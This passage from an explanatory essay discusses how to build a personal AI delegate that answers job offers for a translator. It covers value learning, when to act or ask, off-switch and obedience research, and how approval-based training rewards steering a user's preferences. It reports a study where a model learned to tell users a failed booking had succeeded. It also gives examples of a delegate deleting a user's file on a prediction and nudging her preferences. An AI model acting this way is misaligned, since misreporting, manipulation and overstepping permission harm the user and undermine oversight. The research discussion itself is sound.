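Stuart Armstrong tried to turn the second of Carlsmith's options into something close to an engineering plan. In the Future of Life Institute's (2019) summary of his research agenda, people first build in the right assumptions, and an AI then does most of the work of inferring a person's preferences. The AI starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their own mental models, and combines them into one utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. Preferences about preferences can change the weights given to other preferences.

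Suppose accepting a novel, compared with declining it, scores +4 for Mara's wish for credit, −1 for her income and −2 for her evenings. The total is +1, so she should accept. But she has written that she doesn't want vanity to run her career. If the builder halves the weight of credit for that reason, the total becomes 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 and she should decline. If the builder cuts the weight by a quarter instead, the total is 0, which favors neither choice.

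Mara never said how much less her vanity should count. Carlsmith asks why the higher-order wish should take priority at all, given that both are just desires. Armstrong acknowledges that his method involves such choices, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, with enough safeguards that different choices don't lead to disaster. That aim is sensible for avoiding catastrophes but less useful for a novel, where both answers are tolerable and Mara wants to know which one fits her own values. The delegate should at least try several reasonable weightings and treat the matter as open if they give different answers.

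Armstrong's agenda also suggests that an AI might have to nudge people towards the synthesised preferences, because they would rebel if a machine told them what they really wanted. For a personal delegate, that rebellion is valuable evidence that the synthesis is wrong.

### Narrow and ambitious learning

Most of Mara's emails don't require extrapolating her values that far. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after they die. A narrow learner picks up the smaller goals they are pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors they would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term plans with very different ones that might serve their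 deeper values better.

*What is narrow value learning?* explains that the ambitious version is so difficult because people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations they have never seen. Mara knows what she thinks of late payers, but she may have no criteria for judging the memoirs of a politician she despises.

Christiano doubts that narrow learning will be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people can, but he thinks it can do more than it first appears. A system could learn how someone deliberates and help them avoid mistakes without knowing what they will conclude. It could also keep asking them questions as circumstances change.

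### Simulated reflection with a language model

If Mara doesn't have a month to think about the memoir, her delegate can try to do some of the thinking for her. Oleg Trott's *Alignment* proposes the simplest method, which is to tell a language model to do what a named person would have wanted after careful thought. The instruction refers to the person as they were before the AI became superhuman, so the AI has no reason to manipulate them into wanting something easier.

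A critic in the discussion that followed objected that a model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt with whatever would probably come next on the internet, rather than do what the prompt says. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", it will write fiction, because no such factory exists, and a more capable model will do so more reliably. Published accounts of translators struggling with career decisions may likewise favour art over money, since translators who easily chose to take the manual had less to write about. Commercial models do more than continue text because developers train them further, but that training introduces default opinions, like those seen in the voting experiment.

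A single simulated reflection is therefore weak evidence. A more careful procedure would go like this:

1. List the facts and values that bear on the offer, with the passage in the record that supports each.
2. Have the model reason from them as Mara and reach a verdict.
3. Repeat this many times, changing the order of the considerations and switching between fair descriptions of the offer.
4. Compare the verdicts for each order and description separately.
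5. Run everything again without Mara's record, and with another translator's record in its place.

The results for two of her offers might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Politician's memoir: runs that accept | Cookery book: runs that accept |
|---|---|---|
| Her record, money first | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Her record, subject first | 34 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| No record | 61 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

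Overall, 58% of the runs with Mara's record accept the memoir, but that rate changes by 48 percentage points depending on what comes first, so the delegate has not found a settled preference. Mara herself may be that changeable, or the model may be sensitive to order.

The cookery book looks far safer, with 94% acceptance and almost no effect of order, but the model gives the same answer when it has no information about Mara. The runs may agree because the model makes a strong assumption about what freelance translators do with cookery books. That assumption may be right about Mara, but repeating the question can't confirm it, because every run uses the same model and the same incomplete record.

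A standard formula from statistics shows how little repetition can be worth. If the errors of n runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of those runs is only as informative as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 200 runs are equivalent to about two independent runs. The builder can't estimate this correlation from the runs alone, because finding the errors requires Mara's real answers. Using models from several companies helps somewhat, though they were trained on much of the same text.

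The other extreme is to make the simulated Maras more varied. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes extrapolating versions of a person from different dates and along different paths, then seating them in a parliament where they vote and trade. A delegate could do this in a small way by starting one group of runs from Mara's record from three years ago. If the simulated Maras in that group want the memoir and the present ones don't, she has probably changed, and the builder can ask her about that specific change. The parliament is less convincing as a way of deciding. One commenter asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

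If Mara has not yet formed a preference about the memoir, simulation cannot find one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses a language model to guide the real user through the reflection that would form one. Such tools could demand a lot of the user. Forethought's *Design Sketches* imagines an endlessly patient coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where this would help.

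The two approaches work well together. The delegate can run its simulations first to find which consideration changes the verdict, then take ten minutes to ask Mara about that one. For the memoir, it would ask how much the author matters to her if nobody learns she was the translator.

### "Like the user, but with higher quality"

Gwern wants a guardian angel to produce what its principal would produce, but with higher quality. A critic of the proposal replied that this would require solving nearly all of the alignment problem, because somebody would have to take a model that imitates a human and make it smarter while keeping it on the side of the actual human and not corrupting its values.

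The objection is strongest where quality is a matter of judgment. Everyone agrees that a delegate should make fewer arithmetic mistakes than Mara. But she also takes four days to answer a difficult client, asks for less money than she could get, and turns down work from people who are rude to waiters. A builder who wants to improve on her has to decide which of these are faults. If hired raters decide, the delegate will act on their idea of good sense.

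Gwern can reply, as he does about value extrapolation, that his aims are modest and the system asks a lot of questions. This is a good answer where the principal can recognise an improvement. Mara, for example, can tell that the delegate was right about the payment terms, and she can quickly confirm that her rule about gambling covers mystery prizes.

Asking her when the delegate is unsure works less well for the novel and the braces, because she has no ready reply. It also assumes that the delegate will be unsure at the right moments. In the invented cookery-book runs, the model was confident with or without her record, so a delegate that asked only when its runs disagreed would never have asked her. Modest aims therefore protect a delegate only while it keeps to them, and a request to be more decisive pushes it towards cases where they no longer apply.

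### When to stop

The delegate should stop extending Mara's values when any of the following is true:

- She would need more than a short explanation to agree, or she has heard the explanation and still disagrees.
- The verdict depends on the order of the considerations, or on which of several fair descriptions or weightings the delegate uses.
- The model reaches the same verdict without her record, and nothing else that she has said or done supports it.
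- The next step relies on an earlier extrapolation that she has not confirmed.
- The result would rank two values that she has left unranked, or replace one that she holds.

The delegate should also limit how much extra thinking it imagines the person doing. In the discussion of Trott's *Alignment*, one contributor guesses that extrapolation is fairly stable for someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information. Beyond that, it may split into many different answers. Mara's delegate can use a much smaller limit, such as what she would decide after a free weekend with the contract and her accounts. She can picture that version of herself, and when she occasionally has a free weekend, she can check the delegate's prediction.

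Yudkowsky says that when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. He also suggests trusting a distant extrapolation more as a reason against an action than as a reason for one. Both rules need adjusting for a freelancer, because offers expire and turning down work can hurt her as much as taking it. A far-fetched worry about the memoir is a good reason for the delegate to warn Mara, but not to refuse on her behalf. While the offer is still open, the delegate should tell her that its verdict depended on whether the money or the author came first, and ask which matters more to her.

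## Decide when to act, ask or wait

Mara may be annoyed that her delegate asked her about the memoir, since she asked for a more decisive delegate because she finds such questions hard. Whether the delegate was right to ask depends on what she meant by "decisive" and how much a wrong guess would harm her.

### Four meanings of "more decisive"

| Meaning | What the delegate does with Mara's offers |
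|---|---|
| Faster | Replies on the day an offer arrives |
| Firmer once decided | Leaves an accepted job alone unless the facts change |
| Willing to break ties | Picks one of two jobs she likes equally |
| Willing to take more risk | Takes a job that may pay very well or not at all |

By acting quickly, the delegate only reaches Mara's existing answer sooner. By holding firm, it protects that answer from her second thoughts at two in the morning, though it should still reconsider if the client moves the deadline. It can break a tie without harming her if she is truly indifferent between the options. But she can't rank the novel against the braces, so the delegate shouldn't treat that choice as a tie unless she has said that a coin flip will do.

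Taking more risk changes what Mara can gain or lose. Suppose one publisher offers her $1,000 in advance, while a start-up offers $2,400 on publication but has an even chance of going bust before then. The start-up's offer is worth $200 more on average, but half the time she would work for nothing. If she has always taken the safe money, a delegate that picks the start-up is no longer acting as her.

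*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that people's attitudes to risk strongly affect which actions they approve of. It discusses whether an agent acting as a user's proxy should copy that user's attitude, or whether developers should set or tightly limit the agent's attitude. For a delegate that answers "as me", copying is the obvious default. If Mara wants bolder choices, she should permit them separately, with a limit such as one unpaid job a year.

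### Sharpening

Sharpening can also make a delegate more decisive by accident. It turns a person's mixed tendencies into a stronger tendency towards the most likely option. Suppose Mara accepts 60% of borderline offers and nothing in her record predicts which ones. An imitator that accepts 60% at random would match her on 52% of offers, because they would both accept 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and both decline 16% (0.4 × 0.4). A delegate that always accepts would match her on 60%.

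A test that scores agreement one offer at a time therefore gives a higher score to a delegate that never declines an offer. Mara would accept 60 out of 100 such offers, but that delegate would accept all 100, and she would have to do the translations.

Builders can control sharpening with a setting called temperature, which language models also have:

P_T(a) = P(a)^(1/T) / Σ P(b)^(1/T)

P(a) is the probability that Mara picks option a, the sum covers every option b, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the delegate picks each option with the same probability as Mara. As T falls towards 0, it comes closer to always picking her most likely option. Lowering T has the same effect as raising α in the noisy-choice formula.

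| Temperature | Borderline offers the delegate accepts | Offers on which it matches Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 57% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 60% |

Sharpening does no harm if her refusals were lapses that she regrets, but sometimes the variety matters. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients, one of whom might want a Michelin star on two nights out of three. In the paper's simulation, a client quits when the bookings fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the pattern the client wants. A sharpened agent would book a starred restaurant every night. Each booking would fit "a star every night" 1.5 times better than the client's pattern, so the client would leave within twelve bookings, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

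Mara's refusals may similarly keep her weekends free. Her delegate can give every client a prompt, definite answer and still accept only about 60 of the 100 borderline offers, choosing the ones that best fit her calendar. Its builder should also record the delegate's decisions separately from Mara's, because retraining on sharpened decisions would sharpen them further.

### When to act without asking

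Let p be the probability that Mara would endorse an action, l the loss to her if she would not, and c the cost of asking her, including the interruption and any delay. If the delegate acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)l. If it asks and she has an answer, it does what she wants and the only loss is c. So it should act when

(1 − p)l < c

Suppose p is 90% and c is $5. The delegate should agree to a phone call at a slightly awkward hour, where a mistake would cost Mara $20, because the expected loss is $2. It should ask about a small job that would cost her $100 to get out of, because the expected loss is $10. With these values, the largest loss it should risk without asking is c/(1 − p), or $50.

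Eric Horvitz argued in the 1990s that automated agents should weigh the expected downsides of acting against those of deferring to the user, as Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) note in *Assistant or Actor?*.

Mara's request for a more decisive delegate is a sign that questions and delays cost her more than the delegate had assumed. The delegate might raise c from $5 to $12, which raises the largest loss it will risk from $50 to $120. It would then accept the small job on its own but still ask about a contract that could cost her $1,000.

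Her request isn't evidence about p, because wanting quick answers doesn't make her more likely to want a particular job. If the delegate misread the request as general approval and raised p from 90% to 99%, leaving c at $5, it would risk losses of up to $500 without asking.

Declining an offer also has an expected loss, pm, where m is what Mara loses when the delegate turns down something she wanted. The delegate should compare this with (1 − p)l for accepting and c for asking, and choose the option with the smallest loss. Suppose p is 50% and either mistake would cost $20. Accepting and declining both have an expected loss of $10, so the delegate asks if a question costs $5, and accepts or declines without asking if a question costs $12.

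Sometimes the delegate should wait. Suppose an offer closes on Friday, and on Thursday another client will confirm whether it needs Mara in the same month. A clash has a 30% chance of happening and would cost her $300, so accepting now has an expected loss of $90. If the job is worth $400 to her and there is a 5% chance that someone else gets it before Thursday, waiting has an expected loss of at most $20. The delegate should therefore wait, but it should also record what it is waiting for and when it will stop waiting. Otherwise it may let the offer lapse, as Mara would have.

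### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that Mara has an answer to give. If the probability that she has one is k, asking is worthwhile only when k(1 − p)l is greater than c. For the $100 job, with c at $5, asking is worthwhile if k is 100%, because k(1 − p)l is $10, but not if k is 40%, because it is then only $4. Taken literally, the formula implies that in the second case the delegate should go ahead without asking, because Mara probably has no answer.

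This may be acceptable for a small job, but it is a poor way to decide about the memoir. If Mara has no view, the delegate has no good reason to be 90% sure she would endorse accepting. It should look for an easier question, like the one about the money and the author. If that fails, it can choose whichever option is easier to undo, or follow a tie-breaking rule she set in advance.

The delegate's estimate of p may also be wrong. Suppose it is 90% sure about a class of decisions where a mistake costs $20, but is right only 70% of the time. The expected loss from acting is then $6 rather than $2, so it should have asked, at a cost of $5. Its ordinary questions won't reveal this error, because it asks only when it is less sure. To detect such errors, a builder can have it also ask about a random one in twenty of its confident decisions.

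The value of c also changes during the day. Mara can easily answer one question over breakfast, but by the tenth she may be approving things without reading them. The delegate should therefore raise c after each question and group the questions that can wait.

### Why an uncertain delegate should defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine has an incentive to let a person stop it. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

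Suppose Mara's delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that a job is worth $100 to her and a 40% chance that it would leave her $80 worse off. Accepting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = $28 on average, and declining is worth nothing. If the delegate asks and Mara always chooses correctly, she takes the job only when it is good for her, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = $60. Asking therefore gains $32 over the best thing the delegate could do alone. In general, if U is the value of the action to her, the gain is the smaller of these two amounts:

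- P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the benefit she would miss if the delegate always declined
- P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the harm she would suffer if it always accepted

A robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, as long as asking has no downside of its own. But it gains nothing from deferring if it is certain about what the human wants, or if it treats her answer as random, because a random answer can't help it choose.

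Human error weakens the case for deferring. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. To model error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy-choice formula. With only two options, the probability that the human lets the action go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is 1/α, so a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 50, asking Mara is worth about $47, which is still better than accepting without asking. If β is 200, it is worth about $24, and the delegate does better by accepting the job on its own.

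Later work extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, whatever the robot believes and whatever mistakes the human makes, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only when it remains uncertain about those preferences. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

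Anyone who asks for a more decisive delegate, as Mara does, admits to having trouble making decisions, and the delegate might start treating them like the toddler. Mara's record, with its 24 lapsed offers, shows that she often fails to answer, so the delegate has reason to doubt that she will reply by Friday. But it doesn't show that she chooses badly when she does answer, so it gives the delegate no reason to distrust her yes or no.

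The delegate may also need to decide whether to overrule a clear instruction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on its best estimate. The paper proves that the second robot can do better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders, but only by sometimes disobeying. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more but takes longer to learn, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of the person's preferences.

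The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations where the model left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer, since it made the robot more obedient and the robot still eventually did better than the one that simply obeyed. For example, if Mara's delegate tracks fees, deadlines and subjects but not who recommended a client, it may conclude that she has made a mistake when she tells it to take a badly paid job for a friend of her brother's.

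Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period of obedience. In one simulation, the robot followed its first ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model couldn't explain too many of them, it was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying. Mara's delegate can do the same with her first instructions and list the ones it can't explain, so she can tell it what it has missed.

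### Imitation with questions

The delegate's decisions also affect the situations it faces later. If it accepts one job too many, Mara's calendar may become more crowded than it ever was in her record, so the delegate would have to guess how she would handle the next offer.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. Over T steps, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes, because each one can lead it into unfamiliar situations. For a 1% error rate and 20 decisions in a row, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the errors did not compound.

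Their remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's own behaviour.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any one of them within a few steps. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Mara can recover from a clumsy email by apologising, but not easily from signing away five years of exclusive rights to her work. So the delegate can learn about emails from her corrections, but it has to ask her before signing the contract.

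Gwern cites this result to support his plan for guardian angels. He thinks frequent questions can get such a system beyond 99% autonomy, but not to 100%.

The travel-agent simulation tested a method that decides when to ask. The imitator keeps many models of the person and, for each possible action, uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability. Here is how it would work for one of Mara's offers:

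| | Accept | Decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Lowest probability | 50% | 30% | 80% |

The delegate accepts with probability 50%, declines with probability 30% and asks Mara with probability 20%. As her answers rule out some models, the predictions of the rest differ less and the delegate asks less often. If all the remaining models gave Mara a 60% chance of accepting and a 40% chance of declining, the delegate would never ask, and it would accept 60% of the time. The method distinguishes the delegate's uncertainty about Mara from her unpredictability, and it doesn't make the delegate's choices more predictable than hers.

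Across 20 runs of the simulation, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Most steps needed no recommendation, so this was roughly 4% of the actual requests. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event, such as a disaster, that would be extremely unlikely if the person acted throughout stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. They reason that if someone never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason not to do it. Mara's delegate should therefore be especially wary of anything she has never done, such as paying a client's supplier, even if it can't think of an objection.

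The main weakness is that one of the imitator's models must describe the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. If every model omits the same consideration, their predictions will match and the delegate won't ask. The method also only imitates, so it would copy Mara's lapses.

### Risk across many decisions

Suppose a rush job has an even chance of earning Mara an extra $200 or costing her $100 in penalties. She turns it down because she hates paying penalties. Her delegate may see 100 such jobs a year. If the outcomes are independent, accepting them all would gain her $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing money over the year. The delegate could refuse each job, as she would, or treat all 100 as a single, very good gamble.

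This is a small version of what Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made each choice, or for whoever is responsible for the combined effect of many such agents. In a post for LSE, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma argues that these two perspectives can lead to different designs whenever there is risk, even if the agents' choices don't affect one another.

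People's own attitudes don't settle the matter. In the abstract for a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Thoma notes that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. This is irrational under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change. Mara could become consistent by being either bolder about single jobs or more cautious about the whole year.

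A company that develops delegates for a million users might find that a bold policy raises their average income but ruins one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. The company's overall figures would look excellent, but the higher average wouldn't help the people who were ruined. The company's attitude to risk across all its users is therefore a bad substitute for Mara's attitude to risk in her own life.

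Her own yearly total is a more reasonable basis if the gambles are small and independent and she could afford a bad run, but she has to choose it. To cover many decisions with one question, the delegate can show her the figures for the year and ask whether it may accept such jobs until the penalties reach, say, $500.

### How assistants respond when users ask them to decide

A delegate inherits some habits from the language model it runs on. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on two habits that matter here: asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. They used GPT-4.1 to write 500 questions for each habit and OpenAI's o3 to mark the answers.

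In the tests about important decisions, an invented user asks the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the reply. In early trials the models consistently left the choice to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. With these added, the models averaged only 39.2% on leaving the decision to the user. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

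| Developer | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

The added arguments are much like Mara's request. Stress is a good reason to make a decision easier for someone, but it isn't evidence about whether they should quit their job. A low score isn't always a fault, since a principal who has handed over routine decisions wants the delegate to make them. But the models in these tests knew almost nothing about the user and had not been given authority to decide.

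Models scored 24.2% on average for asking clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while the newest four, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. An older Claude model scored 67%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the question, even a word limit. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. But a delegate's prompt contains far more than a word limit, so a builder should test how often the finished delegate asks rather than rely on scores for the bare model.

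### Delegation regret

People can be unhappy with an agent that did its job well. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
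| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or remove. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorisation.

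Checking the assignment had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version. But the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before submitting anything. The email went to another person and could not be unsent. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that these two features together caused the students' reaction, though they can't separate their effects or rule out other differences between the tasks. The email was also the least successful of the tasks. The students were new to agents that act for them, so some of their caution may fade.

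Because of this finding, p in the rule for acting or asking has to be redefined as the probability that Mara would endorse her delegate's acting without asking. This can be much lower than the probability that she would approve of the wording, since she may like the reply and still object that the delegate sent it.

The study proposes permissions for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. It also recommends a preview before anything irreversible or visible to others. If Mara had to approve every email, she would be left with much of the inbox work she wanted to escape. Her delegate could instead show her each reply and send it after a few hours unless she objects, but only if she knowingly chose that arrangement, and only for replies she could take back. Mara leaves messages unanswered, so her silence would otherwise be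 very weak evidence of consent.

### Prediction is not permission

Suppose Mara hasn't opened her half-finished translation of a novel for three years, and her laptop's disk is nearly full. Her delegate predicts with 95% confidence that she will never finish the translation, and deletes the file. The prediction may well be right, but she might still want to keep the draft to reread, to show her daughter, or because deleting it would mean admitting that she had given up.

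The delegate has confused the probability that Mara will abandon the project with the probability that she would endorse deleting the draft. Deleting it also made the prediction impossible to check, because she can no longer finish it. The delegate could have archived the draft or asked her. A delegate can make the same mistake when it predicts the action itself. Even if it is sure that Mara will cut off her own internet access at eight each evening, it isn't entitled to do so for her. She may value making that decision herself, and if it is left to her, she can stay online on an evening when she needs to.

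Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, set a much stricter limit for twin agents, which represent absent colleagues at work by relaying their knowledge and views. By their definition, these agents should never impersonate the person or commit actions on their behalf.

The researchers are mainly concerned for the people who deal with the twin. A colleague who doubts something it says can't tell whether the twin is misrepresenting the person, the colleague has misjudged the person's views, or the language model made something up. The researchers noticed these difficulties while designing a system and have not yet tested them with users. They suggest that a twin should show whether it is passing on something the person wrote or only inferring their view.

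If Mara's delegate could never make commitments, it could only draft replies. That is safe, but the drafts would wait for her just as her offers do. The researchers' worry about recipients still applies to a delegate with more authority, because a client who reads "I'll take it" needs to know whether Mara is bound. When the delegate accepts a routine job within limits she has set, it can tell the client that it is replying for her and is authorised to accept. If it has only inferred her interest, it should write that she may be interested and will confirm.

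### Which decisions to hand over

Abdollahpouri and colleagues arrange decisions along a "delegation spectrum". They consider how well the person can state their preferences in advance, whether the agent can check that a result is good, and how serious and reversible the consequences are. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

| Decision | Preferences easy to state | Result easy to verify | Stakes | How much to delegate |
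|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | All of it |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | Most of it |
| Choose family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | A medium to high share |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Little |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Very little |

How much of a decision to delegate depends on how well an agent can judge the options, not only on the stakes. Choosing a film has trivial consequences, but only the viewer can tell whether it was a good choice. Choosing insurance matters far more, but the paper suggests delegating more of that decision because an agent can compare premiums and cover. The person still has to take part in the final choice.

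Mara's offers fall along this spectrum. A manual from a regular agency, at her usual rate and in a free week, is close to the printer paper, so the delegate can accept it at once. A long contract from an unfamiliar agency is more like the insurance, so the delegate can check the terms and bring her a recommendation. The memoir is closer to the honeymoon, even though its fee is easy to check.

Mara may not answer the delegate's question about the memoir either. Before the offer expires, the delegate can ask the publisher for another week and a sample chapter, since neither request commits her to anything. If the publisher refuses and Mara still hasn't replied, the delegate should follow the default she chose for such offers. If she never chose one, it should tell the publisher that she hasn't decided, so the publisher can still offer her more time.

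## Keep the delegate from steering the person

Suppose Mara's delegate has answered her job offers for a year, and she now approves of nearly everything it does. The delegate may have learned her preferences, or it may have changed them to match its choices. Her approval looks the same either way, so a builder who trains the delegate on that approval rewards it for changing her preferences as well as for learning them.

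### How approval rewards influence

Mara wants literary work, which is scarce, so a delegate that serves this wish will often disappoint her. Manuals are plentiful, and a delegate could please her more often if she came to prefer them. It could encourage that preference without lying, by opening every message about a novel with the low fee and every message about a manual with the free weekend she would have afterwards.

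Here are some invented approval scores, from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Score by her original wishes | Score she gives later |
|---|---|---|
| Serve her present wishes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nudge her towards easy, plentiful jobs | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A builder who looks only at the person's later approval scores will choose a delegate that nudges her. The delegate can learn to do this without planning to change her, because training reinforces whichever small variations in wording and timing earn more approval.

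Nudging also becomes more attractive over longer periods. Suppose it earns 0.4 in the first month, while Mara still has her old wishes, and 0.9 in every month after that. Over n months it earns 0.4 + 0.9(n − 1), while serving her earns 0.7n. Nudging is behind after two months (1.3 against 1.4) but ahead after three (2.2 against 2.1), and its lead grows to 1.9 after a year (10.3 against 8.4).

### A model in which wishes can change

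Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ scores each step as a person in state of mind θ would score it. T gives the probability of what happens next:

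T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action a can change both the world, from s to s′, and the person's state of mind, from θ to θ′. This is a problem because the person may score the same action differently in θ′ than in θ.

In the paper's example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 now, but would score it at +100 once the AI had converted him. No policy is best by both his current standards and his converted ones. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two later scores of +100 outweigh the first −100.

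Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such an AI could have. Applied to Mara, they look like this:

| Objective | Whose wishes score the delegate | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Mara's at each moment | Changing her wishes can pay |
| Final reward | Mara's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Mara's at the start | The delegate holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
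| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the delegate | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Mara's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the delegate | Very few useful actions may remain |
| Myopic reward | Mara's now, for the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the delegate can't plan |
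| Privileged reward | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

A delegate scored by a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to change that person. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

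ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every set of wishes the person could come to have must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve by one set of wishes without making it worse by another. Suppose these are Mara's scores:

| | No delegate | Serve her present wishes | Nudge her |
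|---|---|---|---|
| By her original wishes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| By her changed wishes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Serving her passes because it scores above 0.5 in both rows, while nudging fails in the first. But if a changed Mara found novels so tedious that she scored serving her at 0.45, both policies would fail and the delegate would have to do nothing. Mara would then lose help she wants today because of wishes that only nudging could have produced.

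Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent steering either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A system that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust, but it can also gain from slower kinds of influence. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that changing the person becomes the best policy over a long enough period if the person's new wishes allow a higher average score than the old ones ever could. Mara's 0.9 and 0.7 meet that condition.

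The scores alone can't show whether the influence is wrong, because that depends on how the change came about, which they don't measure. Suppose the delegate had instead helped Mara give up the contempt for commercial work that she took from her teacher. Her scores could be the same, 0.4 before and 0.9 after, and many people would call that good advice.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

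An early experiment produced this kind of influence in small language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

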